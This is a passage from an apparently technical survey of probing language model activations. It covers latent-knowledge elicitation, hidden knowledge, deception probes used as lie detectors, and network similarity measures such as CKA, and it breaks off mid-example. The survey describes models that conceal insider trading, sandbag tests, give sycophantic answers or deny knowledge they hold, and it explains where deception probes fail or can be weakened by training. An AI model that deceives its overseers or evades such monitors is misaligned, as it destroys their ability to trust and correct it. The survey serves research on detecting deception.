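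### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In all these experiments, people knew the right answers and the models had no reason to give wrong ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, by Alex Mallen and colleagues, tests whether a probe still finds the right answer when a model's output is systematically wrong. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. The training labels were correct when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and followed a mistaken rule when "Bob" appeared. For addition problems, Bob's rule accepted a result only if its first digit was one too high, so 23 + 45 = 78 counted as true.

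The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice. There, the right answer and the model's output coincide, so a probe could learn either, much as the direct translator and the human simulator both fit the simple cases in the diamond example. Prompts with Bob reveal which one it learned. The study reports the share of the performance gap that a probe recovers,

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

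The ceiling comes from a probe trained on Alice's prompts with correct labels, and the floor from one trained on Bob's prompts with Bob's labels. Both probes use the last layer and are scored against the right answers.

The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89 per cent of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe reached 0.79, recovering 75 per cent of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. The models therefore still represented the right answer while giving a different one.

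Probes on early layers detected little, while probes on middle layers usually still tracked the right answer when the name changed to Bob. Probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over chance was at least 95 per cent of the best layer's. This choice requires labels only for Alice's prompts.

Contrast-consistent search rarely reproduced Bob's wrong answers, but it recovered only 54 per cent of the gap in the harder test. It needs no labels, so the researchers also trained it on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. The figure then fell to 15 per cent.

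These models learned a simple mistake on top of existing knowledge, which may make that knowledge unusually easy to recover. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue that many earlier test models were not a demanding test because the information they withheld was too easy to extract. They released harder ones in October 2026.

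### Comparing probes with direct questions

Probes often outperform a model's outputs even in ordinary models, where there is no Bob to explain a wrong answer. To find out why, *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared linear probes with direct questions on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The table gives the accuracy for GPT-J in per cent. The last column is the accuracy of a weighted average of the two methods' probabilities.

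| Dataset | Direct question | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Factual claims (CREAK) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probe's lead to *calibration*. A method is well calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70 per cent are right. The probes were well calibrated, while the models' direct answers were often far too confident. In many disagreements, the model gave a confident wrong answer and the probe only slightly favoured the right one. Such a case is evidence that the model is overconfident, but not that it represents the right answer and fails to output it.

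In other cases the two methods succeeded on different questions, which is why combining them helped on SciQ. CREAK was the only dataset where the probe was often confidently right while the model was confidently wrong. The model's direct answers on CREAK were no better than guessing, and the researchers, who used only one prompt for each experiment, thought a better prompt would probably change the result.

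The probes were also trained on labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the same kind of examples, its direct answers scored higher than the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lower by 1.7 on BoolQ. A fair comparison between internal and expressed knowledge therefore has to account for what the probe learned from its labels.

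### Measuring hidden knowledge

A probe that recognizes a wrong answer may detect only that the model is uncertain, without showing that it knows the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore measure knowledge by ranking many possible answers to the same question. If *A* is the set of correct answers, *B* the set of plausible wrong ones and *S* a function that scores answers, then

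*K* = (number of pairs with *S*(*a*) > *S*(*b*)) / (|*A*| × |*B*|),

counting every pair of an answer *a* from *A* and an answer *b* from *B*. *External* scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. *Internal* scores may also use its activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* if some internal score gives a higher average *K* than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

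One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows the scores for Gemma-2-9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
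| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probability of generating each answer ranks three pairs correctly, so *K* is 0.375. Asking the model whether each answer is true gives 0.625, and the probe gives 1. The probe ranks every pair correctly even though it gives every answer a probability below 0.5, so a test that judged each answer separately would have missed this knowledge.

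Gekhman and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer if it was missing, and used a language model to mark them all. The probe gave a higher average *K* than any external score for every model and type of question. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama, largely because Llama was better at judging answers when asked.

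For 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. This limits the practical use of the hidden knowledge. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. If the correct answer had always been among the samples, accuracy would have been 32.0 per cent.

This is stronger evidence than a difference in accuracy, because the probe ranked answers to questions it had not seen in training. But the probe learned from labelled answers and the external scores did not, so Liu and colleagues' comparison with fine-tuning still matters. The study also tested only a few external scores, while the definition requires the internal score to beat every external score.

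### True, false or neither

A probe with only two possible answers must choose one even when the model has no information about the statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue for a third category, *neither*, for statements where the model's knowledge supports neither the statement nor its negation. They also object to training probes on human labels as if these described the model's knowledge. We can check on a map that Bissau is not in Congo, but a model may never have encountered Bissau. Finally, they object to reading only the last token, because information about truth may be easier to find where the statement is completed.

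The researchers tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For the third category, they wrote statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these statements as true or false, even with an added rule for rejecting uncertain cases. The researchers' own method, which uses every token and trains a separate probe for each category, was more accurate and transferred better to other topics.

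Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, and they take this as evidence that models do not encode truth and falsehood along one axis. But the two directions can fail to be opposites even when a model does use one axis. Suppose that true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and statements with invented names at (0, 1). The direction (1, −1) separates true statements from the rest, and (−1, −1) separates false ones from the rest. These directions are perpendicular, although true and false statements differ only in the first coordinate. The third category could also reflect unfamiliar names rather than a lack of knowledge, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call for tests with more natural examples.

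Their interventions also complicate the case for the difference of means, which had the smallest effect of the four directions tested. They shifted the activation just before the end of a statement and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one. The standardized effect was 0.155 for the difference of means, 0.439 for their own method and 0.411 for Bürger and colleagues' method. Marks and Tegmark had instead measured how a model labels a finished statement, so the direction with the largest effect may depend on which output one tries to change.

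## Probes as lie detectors

The truth directions in the previous section came mostly from statements that researchers wrote or selected. A lie detector has to assess what a language model itself writes, including when instructions, training or social pressure give it a reason to mislead.

### False statements, lies and deception

Suppose that a model answers questions about a used car on behalf of the seller.

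| What the model writes | False? | Represented as false? | Made to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No accidents", when the records in its prompt leave one out | Yes | No | No |
| "No accidents", when the records list one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "It passed its inspection", omitting that the brakes have failed since | No | No | Yes |
| "It can fly", in a children's story about the car | Yes | Yes | No |

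An ideal probe for falsehood would flag every answer except the one about the inspection, which is true. An ideal probe for what the model represents as false would also leave the honest mistake caused by incomplete records unflagged. An ideal probe for intent to mislead would flag the inspection answer but not the story.

Researchers commonly define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. Cooney, Africa and Irving use this definition in *Did you lie?* (2026) and note that the everyday meaning usually also requires an intent to deceive. In practice, a model's "belief" often means the answer it gives consistently when it has no reason to lie.

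### Training on honest and dishonest instructions

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its training data. Each training pair has two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other telling it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researchers insert the same simple factual statement, for example about the size of the blue whale, as the model's response to both prompts, so only the instruction differs.

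A logistic regression then learns to predict the instruction from the activation at each token of the response. The training data leave out the last five tokens, so that the probe cannot learn whether the completed statement is true. To score a new response of *T* tokens, one averages the scores of its tokens. For a linear probe, this is the same as scoring the average activation *x̄*:

(1/*T*) Σₜ (*w* · *x*ₜ + *b*) = *w* · *x̄* + *b*.

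Averaging makes the result less dependent on any single token, but it can hide a short lie in a long response. If five tokens score 10 and the other 95 score 0, the average is only 0.5.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on responses that Llama-3.3-70B wrote itself. In some scenarios the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test of its abilities (*sandbagging*), and in others it played a character with a reason to lie. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, although its training data contained no lies that the model had produced on its own.

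They also reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2 per cent. The error does not affect AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

### False alarms when lies are rare

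A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss every lie. Suppose 5 per cent of honest responses score higher than all the lies, and the other 95 per cent score lower than all of them. The AUROC is then 0.95. But a threshold that flags only 1 per cent of honest responses is higher than every lie's score, so the probe catches none.

Even a good detection rate can leave most alarms false. If a share π of responses are lies, and the probe flags a share *d* of the lies and a share *f* of the honest responses, the share of alarms that are lies is

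π*d* / [π*d* + (1 − π)*f*].

The table applies this to a million responses, of which 1,000 are lies, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

| Detection rate | Lies caught | Lies missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 960 | 40 | 9,990 | 8.8% |
| 73.2% | 732 | 268 | 9,990 | 6.8% |

Correcting the detection rate hardly changes the share of alarms that are lies, but it multiplies the number of missed lies by almost seven. At a detection rate of 73.2 per cent, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07 per cent for half the alarms to be lies. Measuring a rate that low requires many thousands of honest responses similar to those the probe will be used on.

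### Lies with the same words as honest answers

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, divided into seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on instruction pairs have near-chance *balanced accuracy* on most of these datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers left unflagged. The threshold used flags 1 per cent of answers to ordinary requests.

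In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, even though other tests show that it knows it. The benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B, which reads layer 20, has an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies. Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on layer 40 and got an AUROC of 0.936, but the probe flagged none of the 139 lies at the 1 per cent threshold.

The AUROC of 0.936 is also weak evidence that the probe detects lying. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Checking whether a response denies knowledge, without looking at any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916.

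To remove this clue, the researchers compared only the 78 lies and 112 honest answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer." The probe's AUROC fell to 0.779. They also built a *knowledge direction* without using any lies. They inserted the same denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then took the difference between the average activations. This direction scored 0.793, while 97.5 per cent of random directions scored no more than 0.733.

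So the activations probably contain some information about these lies that the words do not. But the lies and honest denials were answers to different questions, and the direction may partly reflect that difference. The direction also worked on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, for which only 34 lies were available.

### Models trained to lie

Most of these lies came from models whose prompts gave them a reason to lie. A model that learned to lie during training may be harder to catch. It is also harder to show that such a model is lying, because a model trained to write that the sky is green might represent the sky as green, or might have learned only to produce the sentence. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing test models and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

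They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One kind treated the user as a woman and used feminine word forms when translating into French. When asked directly about the user's gender, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew, then denied knowing in its answer.

On prompted lies, the detectors that did not read the reasoning had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained liars, the instruction-pair probe and a classifier based on the model's output probabilities fell to about 0.5. A new probe, which reads activations while the model answers "Did you lie?", reached 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie, which favours this method.

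### The truthfulness spectrum

When a probe fails on a new kind of lie, it may have missed a general truth direction, or the model may not have one. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that models have truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work across many domains to ones that work in only one.

One study tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. It also included *sycophantic lies*, in which the model gave one answer to a science question but switched when a user who claimed expertise preferred another. Probes had AUROCs above 0.95 in the domain they were trained on. They transferred well among the five kinds of truth but were close to chance on sycophantic lies.

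The lowest score, about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, came from a probe trained on a dataset in which the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted *true* statements in this dataset as lies because they violated what the user expected. Reversing the probe's output would give 0.72, so the low score reflects the reversed labels, not a failure to find anything related to truth.

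A single probe trained on all the domains performed about as well in each domain as the best individual probe. So one direction works for all of them, even though training on a single domain may not find it. But the researchers warn that kinds of lies missing from the training data could evade even a broadly trained detector.

They could predict transfer between two domains almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.98) from a modified cosine between the domains' probes:

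*w*_Aᵀ Σ*w*_B / √[(*w*_Aᵀ Σ*w*_A)(*w*_Bᵀ Σ*w*_B)],

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. The ordinary cosine gave an *R*² of only 0.56, because it also counts directions along which the activations hardly vary. The modified cosine is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It is therefore not surprising that a probe transfers well when its scores closely match those of a nearly perfect probe for the new domain. Calculating it also requires that second probe, and hence labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

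Sycophantic lies were closer to other falsehoods in base models, which are trained only to predict text, than in chat models, which are trained further as assistants. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. The researchers suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison does not test whether it causes the behaviour.

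### Personas that deny the facts

When a model plays a character, it is unclear whether a lie detector should judge its statements by the model's beliefs or the character's. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the character. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, using 15 personas such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician.

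In the basic test, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the persona, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. In a stricter test, the researchers placed both the true and false answers after the same persona prompt. They also tested whether probes confuse truth with following instructions. For example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the possible answers were "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

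| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple statements and instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

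The first four probes ranked wrong answers that followed the instruction higher than correct answers that broke it. Natarajan and colleagues saw a similar failure when a model played a Boeing spokesperson and its prompt encouraged it to protect the company. The instruction-pair probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie.

Von Klinski and colleagues developed the last probe in the table. Its training data include questions where the prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer, which separates truth from compliance. Its perfect score on the compliance test is therefore unsurprising, but the persona test was not part of its training. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

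### When the training data contain no deception

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this kind of confusion in a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, and the model is supposed to report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival.

| Who asks | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these cases gets identical labels for both and could learn either. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. A similar ambiguity makes truth probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for the true bit and the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

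Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game well until it gave every rival a false answer. The true bit could still be decoded from the model's final-layer activations on rivals. A probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on these activations, while a probe trained only on allies averaged 0.006.

Testing a probe on additional honest examples does not reveal the problem. In a version with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified every held-out ally case correctly, but on the same rival cases one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

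Besides changing how ambiguous the labels were, mixed training used about 700 examples instead of 350 and included labelled cases of deception, which developers may not have for a model they have not yet caught deceiving. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may also have read a stored copy of the prompt. When the model instead had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a mixed probe on Gemma-2-9B stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model in that version deceived rivals reliably.

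### Targeted probes, personas and varied data

Natarajan and colleagues tried matching the probe to the kind of deception. They first trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B and found that the choice of honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5 per cent. They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, evasion and concealment.

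Across ten datasets, the probe trained with the standard instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate data, had 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because the choice used the test results. On artificial examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. On nine of the ten datasets, a probe trained directly on that dataset reached at least 0.993, so most of the shortfall comes from the training data rather than a lack of information in the activations.

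Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, instead restricted a probe's input. They recorded a model's average activation while it played eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They then found the first three principal components of these averages and trained probes only on coordinates along those components. In Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, this improved transfer between most pairs of datasets, though it lowered some scores.

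The method did not carry over directly to a larger model. On Llama-3.3-70B, Al Zami and colleagues found that probes with three persona coordinates averaged an AUROC of 0.639 on new datasets, against 0.732 for ordinary probes. A single direction, the difference between the average deceptive and honest roles, reached 0.916 after they added ten roles about knowing and denying. It also did better than ordinary probes on Mistral and Gemma, but worse on Qwen (0.453 against 0.559). An ordinary probe trained on several datasets at once matched the single direction on Llama when the researchers excluded the denials of knowledge.

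*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) added pirate, formal, robotic and poetic versions of the responses to the probes' training data. This raised the mean AUROC on four unseen styles from 0.916 to 0.979 in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and from 0.921 to 0.983 in a 27-billion-parameter one. The paper describes the second result as a recovery from 0.485, but that figure comes from a different layer and a different set of styles.

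It is also unclear whether these probes detect lies. In 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" examples, the model answered correctly despite being told to lie. The standard probe scored these cases just as highly as real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. It seems to have detected the instruction to lie, regardless of what the model wrote.

### Probes in deployed systems

A probe takes little compute to run because it uses activations the model has already computed. According to Mahadik and Skapars, developers mostly use such probes as a first filter that triggers a second classifier, which needs more compute, to avoid false alarms. Suppose that, in the earlier example with a detection rate of 73.2 per cent, the second classifier confirms 90 per cent of the lies it receives and dismisses 95 per cent of the false alarms. About 659 lies and 500 false alarms remain, so 57 per cent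 of the final alarms are lies, up from 6.8 per cent. But the system now misses 341 of the 1,000 lies, including the 268 that the probe missed.

Training a model against a probe can weaken the probe.

How reliable a detector has to be depends on its purpose. Cooney and colleagues distinguish between using a detector to find clues in a wider audit and using it to support a confident claim about a model's beliefs, such as that there is at least a 95 per cent chance the model does not believe it has a particular goal. A moderately accurate detector can help with an audit even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. They consider current methods far from able to support confident claims about beliefs.

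## How CKA and related measures compare two networks

Each probe described so far tests for a particular concept in one network. Similarity measures take two activation matrices, *X* and *Y*, computed on the same *n* inputs, and return a single number for how alike they are, without needing a concept or labels. The matrices can come from different networks, different layers of one network, or the same layer at different stages of training. All formulas in this section assume that *X* and *Y* have centered columns.

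### Why matching coordinates fails

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If we swap the third and tenth neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, but two columns of *X* change places. Nothing therefore ensures that networks trained from different random initial weights will have the same feature in the same column.

Pairing similar neurons solves only part of this problem, because many features are spread over several neurons. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi et al., 2019) cites a study that looked for a group of neurons in each of two networks such that linear combinations of either group could reproduce the other. In intermediate layers, even the largest matching groups were very small.

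Two layers can be alike as a whole even when their individual neurons differ. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) trained two small networks on the same simple task from different random weights. The most active neurons in one network looked quite different from those in the other. But after a linear map aligned the two layers, their leading directions were nearly identical, apart from some reversed signs.

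### What a measure should ignore

A similarity measure *s* is *invariant* to a set of transformations if applying any of them to either network leaves the score unchanged:

*s*(*XA*, *YB*) = *s*(*X*, *Y*) for all matrices *A* and *B* in the set.

The smallest useful set of transformations for a measure to ignore contains rotations, which here include reflections and reorderings of the neurons. They preserve all lengths, angles and distances between activations. A measure can also ignore overall scale, so multiplying every number in a matrix by 5 doesn't change the result. The largest set in common use contains all invertible linear maps, which can stretch one direction a hundredfold while leaving the others unchanged.

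Raghu and colleagues argued that a similarity measure should ignore every invertible linear map of the activations. If the next layer multiplies the activations *X* by a weight matrix *W*, we can replace *X* by *XA* and *W* by *A*⁻¹*W* without changing what the network computes. Kornblith and colleagues agreed but objected that such a measure is useless when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs.

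To see why, suppose that *X* and *Y* are both square, with *n* inputs and *n* dimensions, and that both have an inverse. Then *A* = *X*⁻¹*Y* is an invertible matrix, and *XA* = *Y*. For any third network *Z*, a measure that ignores invertible maps must give

*s*(*X*, *Z*) = *s*(*XA*, *Z*) = *s*(*Y*, *Z*).

So *X* and *Y* are equally similar to *Z*, whatever the three networks have learned. If the layers have more than *n* dimensions, we can add rows to make the matrices square and use the same argument. With centered activations, the result holds even with *n* − 1 dimensions. Similarly, a linear probe with more dimensions than training examples can fit even random labels. The problem with similarity measures can arise in practice, because some convolutional networks have more neurons in a layer than there are images in their training set.

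Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the scale of a direction carries information. Gradient descent is sensitive to scale, since a linear network learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Networks trained from different random weights also develop similar large principal components. A measure that ignores scale would give the same score to two networks that agree only in their largest components as to two that agree only in their smallest.

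They therefore recommend a measure that ignores rotation and overall scale but not the separate scales of different directions. A measure that ignored both rotation and separate rescaling would ignore all invertible linear maps, because every invertible matrix is a rotation, followed by a separate rescaling of each coordinate, followed by another rotation.

Ignoring rotation also has a drawback, because coordinates matter inside an MLP. A rotation-invariant measure cannot show whether a concept occupies one neuron or is spread over a thousand. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of word vectors whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark". Rotating these vectors would destroy the meanings, so it makes no sense to treat the rotated vectors as equivalent to the originals.

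### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the method from neuroscience introduced earlier, compares the two networks' tables of differences between inputs. Each *n*-by-*n* table *S* is symmetric, so RSA lists only the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 entries below the diagonal, which we can write as v(*S*), and correlates the two lists:

RSA(*X*, *Y*) = corr(v(*S*_X), v(*S*_Y)).

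In RSA, the user chooses how to measure differences between activations and how to correlate the lists. Kriegeskorte and colleagues based the tables on the Pearson correlation between activations and compared them with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the entries. This version can give a different result after a rotation, because the Pearson correlation subtracts each activation's average over its coordinates, and a rotation can change that average. Rotation has no effect if RSA uses Euclidean distances.

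### Canonical correlation analysis and its variants

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares columns instead, but first looks for the best combinations of them. It finds a direction *w* in the first network and a direction *v* in the second such that the scores *Xw* and *Yv* have the highest possible correlation over the *n* inputs:

ρ₁ = max corr(*Xw*, *Yv*).

It then repeats the search for ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on, requiring each new set of scores to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same network. If *p* is the number of dimensions in the narrower layer, this gives *p* correlations. The usual summaries are their mean and the mean of their squares,

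(1/*p*) Σᵢ ρᵢ and (1/*p*) Σᵢ ρᵢ².

Stretching a direction does not change any correlation, so CCA is invariant to all invertible linear maps. It therefore weights a direction with a millionth of the variance as heavily as the first principal component, even if the low-variance direction contains only noise.

Raghu and colleagues designed singular vector CCA (SVCCA) to remove such noise. It keeps the largest principal components of each network, usually enough to account for 99 per cent of the variance, and applies CCA to them. In one test, they compared two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Restricting a layer of 512 neurons to the top 25 directions that SVCCA found barely lowered the classifier's accuracy, without further training.

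Because of the 99 per cent threshold, a small change in the scale of one column can make the score jump. Suppose that *X* has two uncorrelated columns and *Y* is a copy of the first. If the second column is 9 times as large as the first, it accounts for 98.8 per cent of the variance in *X*, so SVCCA keeps both columns and the score is 1. If it is 10 times as large, it accounts for just over 99 per cent, so SVCCA discards the first column and the score is 0.

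*Projection-weighted CCA* (PWCCA) replaces the threshold with gradual weights. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) introduced it in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. It computes

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |*h*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ|.

Here *h*ᵢ contains the inputs' scores along the first network's *i*th canonical direction, and *x*ⱼ is the *j*th column of that network's matrix *X*. PWCCA gives a correlation more weight when its direction resembles many of the original neurons. The weights come from only one network, so swapping *X* and *Y* can change the result. Using PWCCA, Morcos and colleagues found that wide networks learned more similar activations than narrow ones, and that networks that generalized were more alike than networks that memorized their training data.

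Linear regression is a simpler, related method. It predicts each column of *X* from the columns of *Y* and measures the share of the variance of *X* that the predictions explain. Kornblith and colleagues prove that PWCCA becomes exactly this measure when its correlations and the dot products in its weights are squared.

### Orthogonal Procrustes distance

One can also rotate one set of activations until it fits the other as closely as possible and measure the remaining gap. This is the *orthogonal Procrustes distance*:

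*d*(*X*, *Y*) = min ‖*XQ* − *Y*‖, taken over all rotations *Q*.

The norm ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If the layers have different widths, we can add columns of zeros to the narrower one. No search is necessary, because the minimum has an exact formula:

*d*² = ‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2 Σᵢ σᵢ,

where the σᵢ are the singular values of *Y*ᵀ*X*. They measure how strongly the two networks vary together along pairs of matched directions. To ignore overall scale as well, one first divides each matrix by its norm.

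According to Klabunde and colleagues, the Procrustes distance satisfies the mathematical rules for a distance, including the triangle inequality, which means that if network A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. CKA lacks this property. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) proved the result and introduced a family of distances controlled by a parameter α. At α = 1 the distance ignores rotation and overall scale, and at α = 0 it ignores all invertible linear maps, as CCA does.

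### Deriving linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks, starts from tables of similarity between inputs, as RSA does. In its linear form, the entries are dot products:

*K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ.

*K*ᵢⱼ is the dot product of the first network's activations for inputs *i* and *j*, and *L*ᵢⱼ is the same for the second network. Both tables are *n* by *n*, however wide the layers are. To compare them, we write out each table as one long vector and take the dot product of the two vectors:

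Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ = tr(*KL*) = tr(*XX*ᵀ*YY*ᵀ) = tr(*Y*ᵀ*XX*ᵀ*Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖².

The two sides are equal because the trace, tr, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, stays the same when the last matrix in a product is moved to the front. The left side compares the networks input by input, while the right side compares them feature by feature, adding up the squared dot products between every column of *X* and every column of *Y*.

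This number grows if we multiply either network's activations by a constant. Dividing by the lengths of the two long vectors removes this effect. The lengths are ‖*XX*ᵀ‖ = ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ and ‖*YY*ᵀ‖ = ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖, so

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖).

Linear CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two similarity tables. It is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other, and 0 when no column of *X* correlates with any column of *Y*. Statisticians already knew this formula as the "RV coefficient".

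The "kernel" in the name refers to other ways of filling in the tables. A common choice is the RBF kernel,

*K*ᵢⱼ = exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

which is close to 1 for nearby activations and close to 0 for distant ones. The width σ sets what counts as nearby. Since these tables are not centered automatically, the general formula subtracts their row and column means. Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments.

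CKA and RSA are more alike than their formulas suggest. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) points out that RSA often compares distances, while CKA compares dot products. But subtracting the row means and then the column means from a table of squared Euclidean distances gives exactly −2 times the table of centered dot products. With this step added and the diagonals included, the two methods give the same score. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of brain activity while people viewed scenes, CKA and ordinary RSA had a correlation of 0.91 across brain regions. CKA gave higher scores to one later visual region and lower scores to early visual areas, which the study attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

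### An example with four inputs

The zebras and horses from the first section show what this sensitivity means. Let

*a* = (1, 1, −1, −1) and *b* = (1, −1, 1, −1)

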